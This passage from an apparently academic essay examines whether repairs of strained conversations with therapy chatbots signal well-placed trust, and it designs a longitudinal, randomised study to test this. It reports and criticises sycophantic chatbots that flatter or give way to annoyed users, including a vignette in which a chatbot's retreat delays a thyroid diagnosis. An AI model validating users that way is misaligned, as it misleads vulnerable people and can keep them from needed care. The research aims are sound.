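*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses discussions by users who had noticed ChatGPT's flattery. About 9.5% of them expressed serious concern, for instance that constant validation encourages people to cut themselves off from friends who disagree with them, as Joanna might. About 1.3% reported a loss of trust. One user said the assurance vanished once people realised that the chatbot was designed to please them. By Baier's test, proper trust should survive both parties' being aware of it. If Joanna learned that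 the chatbot would have agreed with whatever she said about her friends, she would probably stop valuing its agreement.

### Dependence

Users may also return to a chatbot because they have come to depend on it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment in which 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke to the chatbot and what kind of conversation they had. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

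The assigned conditions made no significant difference, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to depend on it more and to have more problematic use.

These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily or to trust it, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Still, frequent returns and high trust were both more common in this sample among people who were doing badly, which makes it hard to read either as a good sign.

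*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is more reassuring. It followed 183 people and found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. Three or four weeks is a short time to become dependent on anything, so neither study provides much evidence about people who have confided in a chatbot for a year.

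A user who depends on a chatbot may still be right to trust it, since it may work. But her dependence makes her return weak evidence that it does. It would be more informative to know whether she can go without it for a week, and whether she would still choose it if a therapist had an appointment available soon.

### What misplaced trust can cost

Suppose Tom is tired, low and always cold, and he talks to a chatbot about it most nights. In the second week he complains that it keeps lecturing him about sleep. It apologises and stops, and from then on he finds it easy to talk to. Four months later he sees a doctor about something else, and a blood test shows an underactive thyroid, which is treatable and can cause all three symptoms.

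Tom had a fair complaint about the chatbot's manner, and the repair fixed it. But the repair also made him trust the chatbot more in general, including its implied judgement that he was dealing with stress. The change of manner was no evidence for that judgement. Because his trust lacked functional specificity, he lost four months of treatment.

Researchers have not yet measured how often something like this happens. The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Each had named a friend, partner or relative they would normally have gone to. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had talked the matter through enough. A randomly chosen person from this group would score higher on this than one from the neutral group about 57% of the time.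 The sycophantic group also expected to need slightly more effort to make the person they had named understand.

A person who feels she has talked enough may also put off talking to a doctor, but this is a guess. In the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent as much time with other people. In the surveys of students in England and Belgium, many chatbot users had also turned to people for help.

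The most serious reported harms are rarer and harder to assess. Cadena and colleagues refer to press reports and legal actions alleging that chatbots played a part in worsening delusions, in suicides and in a homicide, mostly by validating whatever a vulnerable user believed. These allegations can't establish what a chatbot caused, but they describe the harm one would fear from repeated versions of the conversation in which Joanna's chatbot agreed.

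### Conditions on the repair

A recovered alliance score is evidence of well-placed trust only in combination with other facts. These five seem the most important.

1. **The rupture concerned something the user relies on the chatbot for.** Tom's complaint about lectures had no bearing on whether the chatbot could tell that he needed a blood test.
2. **The chatbot responded to reasons.** It gave way if the user supplied new information or was describing her own wishes. Otherwise it repaired the bond and kept its view.
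3. **The change lasted.** When a similar moment came in a later session, the chatbot behaved as it had undertaken to, without the user having to ask again.
4. **The user could have left.** She had some other help that she could realistically use, and she could manage without the chatbot.
5. **Her trust would survive an accurate account of the repair.** If she knew how the chatbot came to apologise, and what it can't do, she would still rely on it for the same things.

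The woman who wanted to ring her sister meets the second condition fairly well. Whether she meets the third depends on the product's memory and on whether a similar misreading happens again, and the conversation doesn't show whether she meets the fourth or fifth. At most, her return is evidence of a narrow trust that the chatbot will drop a mistaken idea of what she wants when she corrects it. It doesn't show whether the chatbot would contradict her if she were wrong about her sister.

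It is fair to check a chatbot against such a list even though clients don't check their therapists against one. Before the first session, a client's trust is already supported by the therapist's training, licence or supervision, or by the fact that he can be struck off, and a repaired rupture adds a little to that. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable backing as a source of therapy, so trust in it depends far more on the repair. A purpose-built chatbot with a good trial behind it falls in between, although a trial that measures symptoms may not show whether the chatbot gives in to angry users.

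The second condition also needs someone to decide when a doubt is justified. That is easy in Joanna's case, since she concluded from one evening at the cinema that all her friends despised her. It is much harder when a user says that her husband is controlling, the chatbot asks whether he is only anxious, and she objects. Coders will disagree about such cases, and when they do, the repair shouldn't count as evidence in either direction.

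A language model usually composes its replies with some randomness, so a chatbot that keeps a justified doubt only half the time will still impress half of the users who test it once. One user sees too few ruptures to tell this chatbot from a reliable one, but researchers could send it the same angry message a hundred times.

Ruptures are still useful even though much of the evidence comes from checking the chatbot directly, because some of what we need to know appears only when the user is displeased. Before Joanna lost her temper, a chatbot that would keep expressing doubt when she got angry would have given her the same reply as one that would stop.

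## How a longitudinal study could test the pattern in chatbot users

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows people through many sessions with a language model, records the ruptures and repairs in each one, and checks whether repair is associated with improvement. Chai and colleagues simulated single sessions and left multi-session therapy to later work. The closest data come from *Anna vs. Judith*, a randomised comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, one psychodynamic and one cognitive behavioural. Each week for four weeks, participants rated only their symptoms and the alliance. Average alliance scores were already high in week 1 (22.3 and 21.7 on a short alliance scale) and reached 25.1 and 24.2 by week 4. But four scores per person are too few to tell a rupture from an ordinary dip.

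A better study could have two stages. In the first, researchers would observe ruptures as they happen over about eight weeks. In the second, they would assign repairs at random.

### What to count as a session

Therapy sessions have set start and end times, while chatbot users come and go. The Ash users in Van Swearingen and colleagues' study had a median of 36 sessions on 19 active days, or about two per active day. The researchers capped recorded session length at 120 minutes in case someone had left the app open.

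A reasonable compromise is to count each chat day as a session, covering everything a user types between 5 a.m. and 5 a.m. the next morning. If every opening of the app counted, the "next session" could begin ten minutes after an argument, before the user's mood had time to change. Weekly sessions would combine a rupture on Monday and its repair on Tuesday into one rating. Midnight would be a poor boundary for the chat day because Wolfe and colleagues found that 66.9% of Ash's users had at least one session between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m.

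A chat day would count as a session only if the user sent, say, at least five messages about her own life or feelings. This rule matters most for general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT, which people also use for unrelated tasks such as finding recipes.

The time between sessions also varies far more than in therapy. Participants in Hull and colleagues' pilot averaged 3.17 sessions a week for the first six weeks and 0.46 a week from then until the six-month mark. Two sessions after a rupture could therefore be five days later or a month later. The researchers should record the time between sessions, include it in the analysis, and collect most of their data in the first six weeks.

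### Measuring each session

At the start of each chat day, the user would rate her distress from 0 to 10. At the end, she would fill in a short alliance scale and answer a question modelled on the PSQ. Rubel and colleagues used the same order, as did *Therapists' recognition of alliance ruptures as a moderator of change* (2018), a study of 84 clients. With this order, the next distress rating comes before the chatbot has had a chance to cheer the user up. She would also complete the PHQ-9 every two weeks, the period its questions cover.

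The PSQ's question about tension would need rewording for a chatbot. It might ask whether the chatbot misunderstood the user, annoyed her or left her not wanting to say more at any point that day. If she answers yes, she would rate how far she and the chatbot resolved the problem. She would rate this again at the end of the next session, because some repairs take that long.

A chat often has no clear end, and a furious user is unlikely to stay for a questionnaire. The app should therefore repeat its questions about the session when she returns. If she doesn't answer either time, the researchers should keep the session and record that she didn't answer.

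Neither questionnaire will catch users like Marta, who agreed to the worry diary without wanting it, so the study also needs coders to rate the transcripts. With 30 sessions each, 300 users would produce 9,000 transcripts, far too many for trained coders, so the study would have to sample them. The case study *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* used sessions spread over a 30-session therapy, then added one with an especially low alliance rating to improve the chance of finding a rupture. A chatbot study could do the same and add a random sample of sessions in which nothing seemed wrong, to estimate how many ruptures the questionnaires miss. Coders using the 3RS rate five-minute segments of video. For typed conversations, blocks of about ten messages would make more sense, since a user may take five minutes over one reply.

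Language models could rate the transcripts that human raters don't read, but they are not yet accurate enough to make the final judgment. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, had models score therapy transcripts for qualities such as empathy and rapport. The scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with those of trained human raters. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a test in which four models rated the working alliance in 859 text counselling sessions. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.50 with experts' ratings, which means they accounted for a quarter of the variation. Neither project measured ruptures, which are probably harder to judge than rapport.

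The researchers would then have three records of each session, and they should decide in advance how to handle disagreements among them. Averaging the records would be a mistake, because a user may feel tension that coders can't see, and coders may notice deference that the user wouldn't call tension. The main analysis could count a rupture if either the user or the human coders report one, and a second analysis could count only those that both report.

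### Finding a rupture in a series of scores

The alliance scores can also help locate possible ruptures, and researchers have published several rules for doing this. Suppose Nadia rates her chatbot on a scale from 1 to 5 after each of six sessions, and her averages are 4.2, 4.4, 4.3, 3.1, 3.3 and 4.3. Something seems to have gone wrong in session 4 and been over by session 6.

The simplest rule is Stevens and colleagues' fixed drop, which requires a fall of at least one point and then a return to within a quarter of a point of the earlier score in three to five sessions. Nadia's fall of 1.2 qualifies, and so does her return to exactly 4.3. Session 6 is three sessions after her last good score but only two after the drop, so whether she meets the timing requirement depends on where the counting starts. A one-point fall is also a larger share of the range on the WAI's five-point short form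 (a quarter) than on its original seven-point scale (a sixth).

Other rules compare the drop with how much scores normally vary. In *Crisis-repair sequences*, Gumz, Brähler and colleagues (2012) described two of these rules and proposed their own.

Strauss and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each client's alliance scores and averaged these across the sample. They counted a rupture as repaired when a client's score fell and later rose, each time by at least that average. If the average among Nadia's fellow users is 0.5, her fall and rise are both large enough.

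Stiles and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each client's scores. They counted a score as a rupture if it fell below the curve by more than twice the typical distance between the scores and the curve. Nadia has only six scores, so her two low ones pull the curve down. It passes through about 3.6 in session 4. Her score of 3.1 is only 0.5 below that, and the threshold is at least 0.86, so it doesn't count as a rupture. Stiles and colleagues would have excluded her anyway, because they left out clients whose scores trended downward overall, and hers fall by an average of 0.11 per session. Gumz and colleagues object that such exclusions are circular, because they remove people who may be doing badly before anyone has looked at outcomes.

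The rule that Gumz and colleagues prefer adds up consecutive falls in score, so it can detect a decline over several sessions. The total must reach one standard deviation, or two in a stricter version, based on the client's own standard deviation or the sample average, whichever is larger. Nadia's standard deviation is 0.58. Her decline starts from 4.4 in session 2 and totals 1.3, which meets both thresholds. Her last score is within 0.58 of 4.4, so the rupture counts as repaired.

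Control charts, which engineers use to monitor factory production, can also show when a score is unusual for a particular person. The chart has a line at the person's average and a limit on either side, and a score outside the limits is unusual. The limits are commonly set at 2.66 times the average change from one score to the next. Nadia's average change is 0.54, so her lower limit is 3.93 − 1.44 = 2.49, and a score of 3.1 is well within it. If the researchers instead calculate the limits from her first three sessions, before the trouble, the lower limit is 3.90. Sessions 4 and 5 then fall outside the limits, and session 6 is back inside. But limits based on three scores are fragile, and a slightly dull evening rated 3.8 would also count as a rupture. Lipner, Muran and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing alliance rupture–repair events using control chart methods*, tried such charts on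 73 patients and found preliminary support for them, but noted that the field has no agreed way to use them.

| Rule | What counts as a rupture | Nadia's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed drop (Stevens) | A fall of 1 point or more | Rupture, repaired |
| Average variability (Strauss) | A fall of at least the sample's average standard deviation | Rupture, repaired |
| Fitted curve (Stiles) | A score far below the person's own curve | None, and she would be excluded |
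| Summed decline (Gumz) | Consecutive falls totalling 1 or 2 standard deviations | Rupture, repaired |
| Control chart, all six scores | A score outside the person's limits | None |
| Control chart, first three scores | The same, with limits set before the drop | Rupture, repaired |

The choice of rule matters as much with real clients. Gumz and colleagues applied the rules to the same ten therapies, each 29 to 35 sessions long, and found 12 repaired ruptures with Stiles's rule, 23 with Strauss's, and 35 or 15 with their own, depending on the threshold. In one long therapy, they found 4 with Stiles's rule and 27 with Strauss's.

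For chatbot users, the fixed drop is the best of these because researchers can apply it as the scores come in. They should use it only to choose transcripts for coding. If Nadia's transcript for session 4 shows a pleasant conversation and she reports no tension, her score may have dropped because she had a bad day.

### The regression

Once each session has a code for rupture and repair, the researchers can ask whether the same person does better after repaired ruptures than after unrepaired ones. The equation for person i could be:

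S(i, t+2) = a + b₁·S(i, t) + b₂·R(i, t) + b₃·P(i, t+1) + b₄·A(i) + u(i) + e(i, t+2)

S is the user's distress at the start of a session, so the left-hand side is her distress at the start of session t+2. R is 1 if there was a rupture in session t and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if she and the chatbot had repaired that rupture by the end of session t+1 and 0 otherwise. A is her average alliance score over the study, u covers anything else about her that stays the same, and e is what remains unexplained.

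Before running the analysis, the researchers subtract each person's average from R and P. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports a rupture in one session out of ten. Her average is 0.1, so the rupture session scores 0.9 and the others −0.1. The estimates of b₂ and b₃ then come from comparing each person's sessions with one another, so a general tendency to quarrel with the chatbot doesn't by itself affect them.

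b₂ is how much more distressed a person is two sessions after an unrepaired rupture than she would have been without the rupture, and b₃ is how much a repair changes that difference. If b₂ is 0.6 and b₃ is −0.4, an unrepaired rupture raises her distress by 0.6 points on the ten-point scale, and a repaired one raises it by 0.2. With b₂ at 0.6, the bolder claim that a repaired rupture is better than no rupture would be true only if b₃ were below −0.6.

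Rubel and colleagues looked one session ahead. Looking two sessions ahead gives the user and the chatbot another session to repair the rupture, but it also gives the user's mood time to improve before the repair. Her better mood may then be why she reconciles with the chatbot, as with Ben, who was sleeping better when he forgave his therapist. For repairs made in session t+1, the researchers should run a second version of the model that also includes her distress at the start of that session. In that version, b₂ no longer captures the rupture's full effect, because the added distress score already includes part of it.

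The study would need many ruptures. Rubel and colleagues estimated the effect of repair from 3,320 ruptures, with a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations. With 300 ruptures, the margin would be about 0.13. The effect they found for ruptures themselves was 0.06, and a study with 300 ruptures could easily miss an effect that small.

### Users who leave

Chatbot users also drop out much faster than clients do. Only 54% of the people in the Ash pilot were still having sessions in weeks 7 to 10, and most of Ash's ordinary users stop sooner. Many may leave because of a rupture, and the regression can't include the later sessions they would have had.

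Suppose 300 users have a rupture. The chatbot repairs it for 100 of them, and 60 (60%) have improved by the end of the study. Another 50 stay without a repair, and 25 (50%) improve. The other 150 leave and never answer another questionnaire. Among the users whose outcomes are known, the improvement rate is 10 percentage points higher with repair.

The true gap in improvement between users with and without a repair depends on the 150 who left. Assume for now that none of them had a repair. If 30% of them improved, that adds 45 people to the 25 who stayed and improved, so 70 of the 200 users without a repair improved, or 35%. The gap is then 25 points. If 70% of them improved, the total is 130 of 200, or 65%, and users without a repair did better than those with one.

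| Leavers who improved | All users without a repair who improved | Advantage of repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 47.5 points |
| 30% | 35% | 25 points |
| 50% | 50% | 10 points |
| 70% | 65% | −5 points |
| 100% | 87.5% | −27.5 points |

The advantage disappears if about 63% of the users who left had improved. This is plausible, because people stop using a chatbot when they feel better or get an appointment with a therapist, as well as when they are fed up with it. Recruiting more users would not reduce the uncertainty, because the same proportion would leave.

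The solution is to keep measuring people after they stop using the chatbot. The researchers should collect a phone number at the start, pay participants for answering the final questionnaire whether or not they still use the app, and phone a random sample of those who don't reply. Suppose they reach 40 of the 150 people who left, and 20 of those 40 have improved. The margin of error on that 50% is about 15 points either way, which puts the advantage of repair between about −2 and 22 points. That range is still wide, but much narrower than the one in the table. The estimate holds only if the people who answered the phone resemble those who didn't.

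The transcripts also include every leaver's last conversation. Coders can check whether the chatbot repaired the rupture before the user left, and count the repairs among the 150 instead of assuming there were none.

### Assigning repairs at random

Even a perfect regression can't rule out that people repair ruptures when they are already doing well, but random assignment can. In the second stage, a detector monitors the conversation as it happens. When it flags a rupture, the software randomly selects, with equal probability, whether the chatbot gives its usual reply or makes an explicit repair.

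The explicit repair could follow the four steps that Chai and colleagues built into their simulated counsellor, which end with an agreement on how to continue. They also included a sensible rule for false alarms: if the client says nothing is wrong, the counsellor goes back to the work. The researchers should write the repair so that the chatbot still expresses any well-founded doubt, as Joanna's chatbot did in the version where it mentioned Priya, because otherwise the trial would only compare two degrees of flattery.

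Because the usual reply may also contain an apology, the trial would test whether a deliberate repair is better than what the chatbot already does. Developers would want to know this too.

Randomly assigning the reply each time a rupture is flagged lets each user serve as her own comparison. The analysis is the same regression, with the random assignment in place of the observed repair. But after eight weeks most users would have had both kinds of reply, and researchers could not tell which kind had affected their depression scores. It would be better to assign half the users a new reply at random each time and have the other half keep their first assignment until the end of the study.

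Researchers would need to randomize memory separately, when each user signs up, since switching it on and off within one person's conversations would be confusing. For half of the users, the chatbot would carry memory between sessions, including a note of anything it promised to do. For the other half, it would start every session afresh. The researchers would tell users which version they had. If a repair needs memory to last, both groups should be equally satisfied on the evening of the repair, but should differ when a similar moment comes up in a later session. Coders could find that moment and record whether the chatbot did what it had promised.

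To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of users who improve, the study would need about 390 users with a flagged rupture in each group. To detect a rise to 55%, it would need nearly 1,600 per group. Testing whether memory changes the benefit of repair would take about four times as many users as detecting a repair benefit of the same size. Only a company with a very large number of users could run the full study.

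### When the detector is wrong

Lee and colleagues found that models rely on explicit phrases, so a detector for real users will probably miss many withdrawals. Missed ruptures don't bias the trial, because only detected ruptures are randomized, but the results apply only to ruptures that a detector can find.

False alarms do more damage because ruptures are rare. Suppose one turn in a hundred contains a rupture, and the detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 2% of other turns. In 10,000 turns, it flags 80 real ruptures and 198 false ones, so only 29% of its flags are real. Even at the 0.5% false-alarm rate in Chai and colleagues' simulations, 62% would be real.

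If an explicit repair increases improvement by ten points after a real rupture and does nothing otherwise, a trial in which 29% of flagged ruptures are real would show a benefit of about three points. Detecting that would take about twelve times as many users as a trial in which every flag is real. Unnecessary repairs may also do harm, since being asked repeatedly whether something is wrong is annoying.

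Human coders can later identify which flags marked real ruptures, but they must see only the messages before the random draw. If they also read the repair that followed, they might be more inclined to code a rupture, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

### Whether trust became better placed

The study needs outcomes besides distress, because lower distress would not show that users trust the chatbot for the right things. The most important is whether people get human help when they need it. Every month, a clinician who doesn't know which version of the chatbot a user has would interview her briefly and judge whether she should see a doctor or therapist. The researchers would then check whether she had contacted one within four weeks. Tom's case, in which a thyroid problem went untreated for four months, would count as a failure on this measure even if he rated his chatbot 5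 out of 5. The clinician would also tell him to see a doctor, because it would be unethical to let him go without treatment for the sake of the data.

The researchers can measure calibration directly. They could list ten things a user might rely on the chatbot for, such as wording a difficult message or deciding whether a symptom needs a doctor, and ask how often she expects it to get each one right. They would then test the chatbot on many examples of each. If she expects it to be right about symptoms 80% of the time and it is right 50% of the time, she overtrusts it by 30 percentage points on that task. A good repair should bring her expectations closer to the chatbot's measured accuracy. If a repair raises all ten expectations equally, it has probably made her calibration worse, because the apology did not change what the chatbot can do.

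A flattering chatbot might inflate people's opinion of themselves, so Van Swearingen and colleagues asked users how strongly they agreed that they had special abilities other people lack. The average hardly changed over four weeks, from 2.19 to 2.18 out of 4. Users also reported how many days they had left home in the past week, which would help show whether a chatbot that repairs ruptures well is replacing time with other people.

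### Privacy and the risk of harm

The transcripts would contain some of the most private things people write. Ash's users agreed during sign-up that researchers could use their data with identifying details removed. That is probably adequate for counting sessions, but researchers should get separate consent before reading someone's account of an assault. Removing names also does little to hide a user's identity when she describes her sister, her employer and her hospital stay, and her sister hasn't consented to the use of her information.

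Min and colleagues paid the people who donated their conversations and removed identifying details on a secure system. Of 281 eligible people, they screened 203 for valid donations and used 22. A longitudinal study could let users withhold any conversation. Since people may be most likely to withhold upsetting ones, the software should record that a conversation is missing without keeping its content. If a model on the researchers' own computers does the first round of coding, the researchers won't need to read most transcripts.

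Researchers who read these conversations may come across a user in danger. If they code the transcripts a month later, they will find out too late, so the study needs a clinician on call and automatic alerts. The random draw should also never apply to a conversation about suicide, psychosis or mania. Those users should go straight to human help.

Researchers should not deliberately cause ruptures with users in distress, although this would be the fastest way to collect them. They could instruct the chatbot to misunderstand every fifth user and assign repairs at random, which would produce clean data within two weeks. But patients in Rubel and colleagues' clinic tended to feel worse after a rupture, and a person who has just told a chatbot something she has told nobody else might conclude that it isn't worth telling anyone. She also can't give meaningful consent to a staged misunderstanding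 that works only if she doesn't expect it.

Waiting for ruptures to happen is slower than causing them, but it exposes users to no extra ruptures. Users who get the usual reply are treated as they would have been without the study. To test what a chatbot does after a serious mistake, researchers can use simulated users, like those of Min and colleagues, instead of people. An independent board should follow the results and stop the trial if either group starts to do clearly worse.

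### Which results would settle it

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish the smallest benefit they would count as worthwhile, such as an increase of five percentage points in the share of users who improve. The pattern would hold for chatbots if explicit repair produced at least that increase, if the increase remained under a plausible range of assumptions about users who left, and if users who got the repair were at least as likely to seek human help when they needed it. Their expectations of the chatbot should also have moved closer to its track record.

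A result of one point, with a margin of error from −3 to 5, would be strong evidence against a worthwhile benefit. If the margin ran from −9 to 11, the same result would be inconclusive, although people would be tempted to report it as a failure.

If the regression showed a benefit but the random assignment didn't, repair would probably be a sign that users were going to recover anyway. If explicit repair brought more users back and raised their alliance scores but made them slower to see a doctor, the fourth premise would be false even if their distress had fallen. If repair helped only users whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions, a repaired rupture would be poor evidence about chatbots without that memory.
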